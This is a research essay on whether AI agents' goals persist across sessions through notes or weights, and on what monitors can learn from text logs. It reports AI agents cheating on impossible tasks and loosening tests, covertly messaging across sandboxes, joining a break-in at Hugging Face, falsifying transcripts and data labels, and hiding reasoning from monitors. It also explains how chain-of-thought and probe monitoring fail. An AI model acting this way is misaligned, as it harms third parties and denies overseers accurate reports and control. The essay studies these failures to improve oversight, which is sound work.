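Running the agent after deleting every trace of Monday and Tuesday from the notes and the code measures how often the weights and the original instructions produce the behaviour by themselves. If the weights are frozen, this test cannot reveal a hidden memory, because the agent receives the same input as one starting fresh. If fresh agents also loosen tests in half of all runs, cleaning the notes will not help.

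The partial deletions are more informative. If replacing only the changelog stops the behaviour, the behaviour depended on the changelog. If the behaviour continues until the code is restored, the agent was probably responding to the tests it had already loosened. The changelog is replaced rather than removed because an agent with no notes may act strangely just from confusion.

Exchanging notes between an ordinary model and one trained to have a known tendency to loosen tests would separate the effects of text and weights more cleanly. Researchers can build such models, as they did with the secret-word models. Each model would continue from its own notes in some runs and from the other's in the rest. The table gives invented percentages of runs with a loosened test for the two extreme cases.

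| Model that continues | Author of the notes | If text carries the tendency | If the weights carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary | Specially trained | 60 | 5 |
| Specially trained | Ordinary | 5 | 60 |
| Specially trained | Specially trained | 60 | 60 |

Twenty runs per row would usually be enough to tell 5 from 60 percent. Telling 5 from 10 percent would take about 430 per row, far more than the ten runs per condition in the investment experiments. Real results would probably fall between the two columns, though Vaid's experiments suggest a different pattern, in which the same notes have a strong effect on one model and none on another.

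The handovers from GPT-4o-mini cover part of this design, since a model continues from another model's history. They don't include a branch where the new model inherits the portfolio without the conversation that led to it. Adding that branch would show how much of the drift came from the conversation and how much from unsold stocks.

The runs also need to last until a test fails, because a tendency to loosen tests cannot appear before then. That may be hours after the notes were deleted. The agent will have written new notes by then, and the experimenter should save each version. If the behaviour returns before there is any sign of it in the notes or code, the weights and instructions are the likely source. If it returns only after the agent has recorded one loosened test as a success, the new text may have helped to bring it back.

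## What deployed agents show about goals lasting for days

Developers rarely delete an agent's notes on purpose, but sessions end, contexts fill up and administrators wipe servers. Several developers have reported what their agents did after these interruptions. The reports cover real work over hours, days or weeks, but without the controls of a laboratory experiment.

### Files that carry a project between sessions

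In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of agents that built large applications over several sessions. At first these agents tended to attempt a whole application at once. According to the description reproduced in kexizeroing's *Harness engineering guide*, the context often ran out in the middle of a feature. The agent in the next session then found half-finished code with no explanation, had to guess what had happened, and spent a long time on repairs.

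A summary of the same account by ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, also describes the opposite failure. In later sessions, the agent saw how much already worked and wrongly declared the project finished. Unlike in the first case, where the agent had lost track of its progress, it could see the progress in the code but probably had no complete statement of the goal to compare it with.

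Anthropic's solution was to have a first session turn the request into files. AI Engineer (2026) describes a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code. Each feature in the list has a flag that shows whether it passes its tests. The engineers wrote the list in JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

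OpenAI gives similar advice for Codex. CSDN reports that the company keeps plans and decision logs in the code repository and gives the agent a short guide to them instead of one huge manual. The logs record the reasons for decisions, which the code doesn't show.

In March 2026 Anthropic described a newer design in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A planning agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A second agent builds the application, and a third tests it. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agree in writing on what counts as finished. They communicate through files.

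One user asked for a program for making simple video games, with a level editor and a few other features. The planner expanded this into 16 features in ten stages, and the written agreement for the third stage alone had 27 criteria. The planner also added music and shareable links, which the user had not mentioned. The planner therefore chose much of what the agents then worked towards, and the builder knew about those choices only from the specification.

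A single agent given the same request produced a game that did not respond to the player's input, while the three agents produced one that worked. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the written plan, because the three-agent system also had a separate tester and cost over 20 times as much.

Newer models needed less of this structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, even when the harness compacted the conversation, so Anthropic cleared the whole context and started a fresh agent from a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineers went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6 they also stopped dividing the work into stages. But when they removed the planner, the builder started without a specification and produced an application with fewer features.

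These tests removed parts of the harness but never all of the text, and the agents still relied on summaries. The tests also covered hours rather than days. The longest design runs Anthropic mentions took about four hours.

### Weeks of Pokémon and a drink that did not exist

In a much longer run, a developer connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game Pokémon Blue in 2025. The player explores a world, trains creatures and defeats a series of opponents. According to PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon*, the first complete game took over 813 hours, or about 34 days, and the second took 406.5 hours. A person needs about 26 hours for the main story.

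*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness. Every 100 turns, a summary replaces the record of the agent's actions. The agent also keeps primary, secondary and tertiary goals, along with contingency plans and other minor goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reads the same context, criticises the agent's play and tries to point out false beliefs. The game stores the player's creatures and possessions, so some progress would survive even if the agent lost all its notes.

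With this support, the agent could pursue a goal for a long time. After losing to an opponent called Misty, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures for the rematch, which it won.

The same arrangement also preserved mistakes. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants a special tea instead. The tea does not exist in Pokémon Blue, but Gemini concluded several times that it needed it, and spent many hours trying to find it or hand it over.

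The idea of the tea must have come from the weights, since Gemini had learned about both versions of the game, but the notes helped preserve it. Once a false statement is in the goals and summaries, the model reads it as established fact on each new call. Engineers call this context poisoning. The second instance was a weak safeguard because it read the same poisoned context, and some of its criticism created new fixations.

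The agent might have made this error even without its notes, because the same weights could have produced the idea of the tea each time it met the guard. In the second game, the developer prompted Gemini to play like a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. It then avoided several mistakes of this kind, which is consistent with them coming from the weights, although the developer had also changed other things. Some other errors may have depended more on the notes, such as the repeated idea that a guard might move if the player walked into a house and out again.

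Developers now treat correcting notes as a separate task. Anthropic, for example, has a process called "dreaming" that organises Claude's stored memory and corrects mistakes in it.

### A message board shared by 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked for days on a project that no person had given them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

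OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was not supposed to communicate with the others. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents discovered they could leave messages there in folder names. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

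Around 95 percent of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI says was trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had a task that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. Submitting those answers would have earned full marks, but the agents had concluded from the paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they obtained each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

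This mistake lasted even longer than a typical search for the tea, and it spread to newcomers, who read on the board that the scorer was strict. From the evening of 9 July until the break-in began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at using deception to pass an inspection that did not exist. The break-in was mainly an attempt to learn more about the scorer.

### What each agent kept and what it read

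Each agent had its task instructions, its own conversation and reasoning, and the files in its sandbox. Some agents ran for several days, and their transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, so they presumably also needed summaries or notes to continue their work. Agents had no access to each other's contexts. They learned what others had found only by reading the board or one of a few smaller places where agents exchanged files.

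The board contained ideas, test results, programs, stolen passwords and requests for help. When each file is counted once, about half of the items that Wijk and colleagues could classify were replies, ideas or other information. A quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5 percent were explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. By the evening of 9 July, the list of folder names had grown to 14 megabytes, far too much to read at every step. Agents began to create separate mailboxes so they could read only what concerned them.

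The board's contribution was clearest after technical resets. Occasionally a sandbox returned to an earlier state, which rolled back the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. Agents started saving copies of their notes there in case it happened again. After one reset, an agent noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. It had no record of writing them in its weights or context, but it could use them to continue.

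Agents also left notes for others that would continue their work. About ten hours after the first message on the main board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked the board's founder for its notes. The founder posted a compressed file with its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that the founder had already inspected a program, and decided not to repeat the work. It went on to send hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to the new agent.

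A smaller goal passed between agents in the same way. On the morning of 9 July, the founder became interested in a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. About a day later, another agent took up the search and found working credentials. The founder did not need to remind anyone, because others had read the request and made it part of their own work.

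### How newcomers took up the aim

When the break-in became the board's main project on 11 July, over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active there joined it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
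| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for opportunities | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents that joined had an assignment, so most did not join because another agent told them to. They had all started with the goal of passing the test, and on the board they found a new way to pursue it. Agents often recognised that the break-in went beyond their task. One noted this and continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It could learn what its peers were doing only from text.

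Some agents came to put the shared project ahead of their own task. Agents with little budget left were often asked to run experiments that could ruin their chance of passing. They could not benefit from the results, which would reach the board only after they had stopped. Several agreed because the information would help the others.

The project depended on running agents as well as stored messages. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. They included all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the break-in. Their messages were still on the board, but activity fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not fully explain the drop, because the break-in had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

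A week later, on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and programs left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software service, according to OpenAI. The files gave the second model information from the earlier activity, which it could not have received this way from a goal stored in the first model's weights. Because the second model could use the files, they did not depend on a private code that only the first model had learned.

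### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They estimate that this covers a bit over 90 percent of the board's activity in the period.

The investigators could not read that much in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search and summarise it. They caught the model making errors and expect they missed others. The number of messages is therefore much more certain than the reasons in the table, which they did not have time to check in detail. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

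They could not run the research model themselves, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced its behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

A more basic limitation is that the main set includes only agents whose transcripts mention the board, with no comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found it. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to take part when their task was harder and when they were allowed to reason for longer. Some of them might have tried something similar alone, but we can't tell from the transcripts how many.

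### A board that came back after OpenAI erased it

Agents had built a message board before the one of 8 July. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file left a note in the same software service, asking others to upload it. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. On 6 July, after agents' heavy use caused an outage, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service, which erased all the messages.

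The tests resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, and that night one of them started the main board. These agents were new runs and the old messages were gone, although Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the agents as persistent because they built a new board after OpenAI had shut down the old one. The agent that started the main board did not know about a smaller board that other agents had set up five hours earlier.

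When OpenAI removed the shared notes, it came close to running a deletion experiment by accident. The behaviour returned within about a day. If the erasure was complete, as OpenAI states, the old notes cannot have caused it to return.

The weights are one possible cause. OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while the earlier board existed. Agents occasionally used improvised channels during training, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a board more obvious to the model later.

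The situation is another possible cause. The agents had impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service where they could see traces of other agents. Any sufficiently capable model might have the same idea under these conditions, even if it had never used a message board in training.

The mailboxes show how hard it is to tell copying from independent invention. An agent created the first clear example on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. Eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. The folders look much the same in all these cases, and the investigators could tell copying from invention only because they had the agents' reasoning.

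Shared training may also have helped the agents understand each other's messages. They often understood notes that seem too short to make sense without more context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks.

Shared weights could give many agents the same tendency to cheat on an impossible test, but could not give them the arbitrary details they had in common, such as passwords, agents' names and who had promised to do which job. The transcripts show agents writing and reading these details.

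OpenAI could learn more about the role of training by giving the same tasks to a version of the research model from before the first board existed, if it has kept one. But after the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrew it from research.

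## What a monitor can and cannot learn from text memory

Investigators of the July break-in could read what the agents wrote but could not examine the model. Most people who oversee agents are in the same position. They can find what they are looking for only if the text contains it and they recognise it.

The table assumes a standard agent, whose weights stay fixed and whose calls pass only tokens to one another.

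| What has to last | Possible carriers | Does a complete text log contain it? | Would a reader recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal content | Instructions, notes, the weights | Yes if it came from text, not necessarily if it came from training | Usually, if a file states it; otherwise perhaps only from what the agent does |
| Progress state | Notes, summaries, code, anything the agent can check again | Yes, once the agent has written it down or looked it up | Mostly, though the reasons for a step may be missing |
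| Free choice | Notes, messages, code, reasoning that the harness keeps | Yes, if a later call can rely on it | Only if the agent wrote it plainly |

The model's weights and a complete log, including any fixed random seed, determine every activation. So if Wednesday's session can rely on a choice made on Monday, something in the log must identify that choice. No comparable proof exists for the last column, which depends on how the agent writes and who is reading.

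### What the log has to include

In the running case, each kind of text answers a question that the others may leave open:

- **Instructions.** Claude can edit CLAUDE.md, so the version on the disk on Wednesday night may not be the one that Tuesday's session followed. Without the earlier versions, a monitor cannot tell who changed 0.1 percent to 1 percent, or when.
- **Reasoning.** The code shows that the agent loosened a test. Often only the reasoning shows whether it believed the test was faulty.
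- **Summaries.** A monitor that has the full conversation but not the summary that replaced it may think the agent ignored a restriction, when in fact the summary had dropped it.
- **Notes.** The agent could write its three secret settings in CHANGELOG.md on Monday, use them on Tuesday and delete them on Wednesday. The final file would show no trace of them.
- **Files and tool results.** These show what the agent knew when it acted, such as which tests had failed.
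- **Messages between agents.** If three parallel calls all loosen the same test, the messages show whether one of them suggested it. Without them, the monitor cannot distinguish an agreement from a shared habit.

The log also needs to record which version of each file a call received. It has to be stored where the agent can't change it, since agents in the July incident falsified parts of some transcripts, and someone has to read it in time. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

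### Readable text that leaves out the reason

Suppose the changelog contains the entry "Relaxed tolerance in one test to 1 percent; all tests pass". Anyone on the project can understand this entry, but they can't tell from it whether the agent had found a mistake in the test or just wanted the test to pass.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both, and checked it on reasoning they had deliberately damaged. Several leading models of the time received high legibility and coverage scores on difficult benchmarks. The scores describe how models write by default, and the researchers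 recommend separate tests for models that try to evade oversight.

Coverage applies to one output at a time, so it is less informative about a long project. For example, Tuesday's reasoning may fully explain a code change by citing a changelog entry. If the harness discarded the reasoning behind that entry on Monday, nobody can check why the entry was written.

Text can also be hard to read without hiding anything important. Some recent reasoning models write with odd grammar or stray tokens. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem only if it keeps a monitor from getting information it needs. By this standard, readability also depends on the monitor, since a faithful chain of thought in French is useless to one that can't read French.

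Hidden encoding in ordinary-looking text is theoretically possible. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do reasoning a task requires in this way.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether it is cheating. The monitor in their experiments is another language model. They score it on cases where they already know the right answer, and they get these cases in three ways.

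An intervention test changes something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and measures whether the model's answers change. The monitor then has to detect that influence. In a process test, the model solves a problem with very few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. If the answer is right, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning. In an outcome test, what the model did can be inferred from the result. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the code passes every test, the model must have tampered with something.

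The score is

TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it allows a fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates.

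For the same reason, the score does not show how useful an alarm would be in practice. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these and clears 99 percent of the other 99,900. Its score is high, at 0.89, but it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale then in use.

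They also found two ways to make monitoring more effective. A developer can use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger model's ability but takes more computation in total. A monitor can also ask the agent follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. If the agent works for days, the monitor has to ask early. If it waits until Wednesday to ask why a test changed on Monday, a new session can answer only from the code and notes, and may make up a plausible reason.

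### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the same tests on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. The monitor also did worse when it could see everything Astra wrote and did.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. But in one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Writing more did not fix this, because the reasoning was legible but didn't mention the opinion's influence.

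On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way to get round the restriction. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment. In the running example, a changelog full of such descriptions would still look harmless to anyone who did not also inspect the tests.

A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. In another, Astra hid a violation less skilfully.

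OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought when a user tells them to, for example by writing only in lowercase. This ability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for a monitor. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one example, the user told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered a history question correctly, which it could do because the question required no written steps.

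Claude has changed similarly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI warns that a few more declines like Astra's would significantly reduce its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. According to a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI has also released data and code from its tests so that other companies can report comparable figures.

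These measurements all concern reasoning within a task, so they are only indirect evidence about notes passed between sessions. Notes may be easier to monitor because a later call must be able to use them, but they are also shorter and leave out more.

### Training that makes reasoning look safe

If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought reveals bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore proposed judging the model on its outputs alone and showing the chain of thought only to monitors that play no part in training. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that the chain of thought can become less revealing even with this precaution.

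Training a model against a monitor that checks only its outputs can also make its reasoning look safer, in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, each token depends on the ones before it, so rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Suppose that an output monitor flags 80 percent of answers that follow openly dishonest reasoning, but only 40 percent of answers that follow innocent-looking reasoning. Training that rewards unflagged answers then rewards innocent-looking reasoning in 60 percent of cases, three times the 20 percent for openly dishonest reasoning.

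Drori and colleagues also tested two countermeasures, which improved the tradeoff between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. The finding is relevant to Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on Astra's chain of thought, but indirect pressure could still have had an effect. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning grew so much during reinforcement learning.

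The same thing could happen to notes. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing projects that reviewers approve, and the reviewers read the changelog, training may favour changelogs that reassure them.

### A goal that no file mentions

A tendency learned in training can affect every session without being recorded in memory. Each session of the coding agent could therefore loosen a test and report the change accurately, but never mention that the agent will do anything to make tests pass. The tendency may not even appear in the agent's reasoning, just as a person who habitually rounds numbers up does not have to decide to do so each time.

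An honest agent might loosen a test for a good reason, so a single loosened test is weak evidence. A pattern across many runs is stronger, especially if the experimenter varies one condition at a time.

The system card for Astra includes a test of this kind by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. Comparing Astra's results under the two prompts gives evidence about what drives the falsification that no single transcript could provide.

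Detecting such rare behaviour takes many runs. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, a sample of 100 runs would contain no cases about 84 percent of the time. An experimenter would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

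OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on a larger sample of 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new ending with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's, but found no action that was part of a broader harmful plan. This is reassuring about single turns, but it provides little evidence about goals that last for days, because the earlier conversation was fixed and Astra had no opportunity to start a plan of its own and return to it later.

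Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6 percent of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41 to 51 percent, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Reading the activations

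The weights and the text determine the activations, but some information may be easier to find in the activations. When a test fails, for example, a tendency to loosen tests might be visible there before the agent writes anything. Activations might also show how the model interprets a suspicious note when rereading it.

A natural language autoencoder translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, *V*, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description of it. The second copy, *R*, tries to reconstruct *h* from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as possible to *h*.

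Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not write this down. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the autoencoder did better than agents with other tools.

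The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. The pair could in principle develop a private meaning for its sentences, like the program that disguised its Catalan numbers. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Normally, the first copy starts by learning from another model's guesses about what the activations mean. When the experimenters replaced these guesses with implausible statements, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore does not prove that the description is right. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that offers such tools, also warns that they can make things up.

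A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations, such as whether the model is cheating. When used to monitor a looped model, which does more of its computation between tokens, a probe can score well just by detecting information already in the input. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model, with 2.3 million parameters, on a task where the input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes identified these cases perfectly after every loop, but so did probes on the raw input and probes on the model before it had learned the task. The probes had detected the opportunity to cheat, which was visible in the input, rather than anything the model computed in its loops.

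The same mistake is easy to make with the coding agent. A probe that reacts whenever a test fails might appear to predict loosened tests, because the agent loosens tests after they fail. To show that the probe detects an intention to loosen a test, an experimenter would have to compare failures where the agent loosens the test with failures where it responds by fixing the code. Fatima's result comes from one very small model and one kind of cheat, so it does not show that probes on larger looped models would fail.

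Companies already monitor activations, but only alongside other methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that uses probes first, then reviews by other models, then reviews by people. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into activation-based tools because it expects monitoring of written text to become less effective. Some of its production monitors use these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defence. That caution seems right, given how easily an autoencoder can learn to write false descriptions. But text monitoring is already getting weaker, and the tools that might replace it are not ready.

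*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that no method based on a model's language can be completely sound, including probes for concepts that people have defined in words. Mickens recommends restrictions that work whatever the model is thinking. One is taint tracking, which marks all data from the model and prevents it from influencing certain parts of the system. In the running case, this could prevent anything the agent writes from changing the 0.1 percent threshold in the final test. The monitor would then not need to work out why the agent wanted to change it.

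This is a good argument for adding such restrictions, but a weaker one against monitoring. Korbak and colleagues accept that reading chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method of oversight does. Fixed restrictions also protect only what someone thought to protect in advance.

### What developers could disclose

Outsiders cannot judge how informative a text log is without knowing something about the model's design. If agents can store activations or send them to each other, even a complete log of their text may lack the most important information. Redwood Research therefore asks AI companies for three things in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

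Companies should regularly report how much hidden reasoning and communication their designs allow. They should report the opaque serial depth of their models, which they could express as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. They should also report whether agents communicate in activations, whether shared memories contain activations, and whether agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches. The reports should cover all models, internal prototypes included, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators could check the reports without seeing the designs by interviewing employees, who could also contact them confidentially.

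Companies should also publish their evidence about monitorability and let outside experts review it, for example every six months. The experts would see unredacted results and run their own experiments. One proposed test checks whether a model can complete a forbidden task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. The model tries this first with a simple prompt, then after special training in case it was deliberately doing badly.

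Finally, each company should publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these designs, what evidence would show that they are safe to monitor, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

Serial depth is the easiest of these to state as a number, and it is known before training begins. But depth alone would have given little warning that Astra's chain of thought would be substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, since OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

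Depth also doesn't capture some ways of passing on hidden information. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their caches while adding very little depth. Sheffield and colleagues add the case of deeply recurrent models that switch from exchanging text to exchanging activations. They also warn that a shallow model might learn skills, possibly including ways to hide its reasoning, by imitating a deeper model's outputs. This wouldn't change the shallow model's depth, so they suggest that companies disclose when they train one model on the outputs of a much deeper one.

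Redwood Research suggests that companies could avoid some of these problems by also tracking how well models perform without writing, relative to their overall ability, and looking for designs that disproportionately improve performance without writing. This would have been informative for Astra, whose time horizon without writing was almost nine times that of GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's test. It would also detect improvements that come from training instead of architecture. However, a company has to build the model before it can measure this.

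The simplest disclosures about memory are the most useful. A company could state whether anything other than text passes between sessions or agents, and whether the weights change while an agent is in use. If only text passes and the weights stay fixed, a complete log must contain every free choice that a later session can rely on, however deep the model is. If activations also pass between sessions, the company would have to keep them, along with the weights needed to interpret them.
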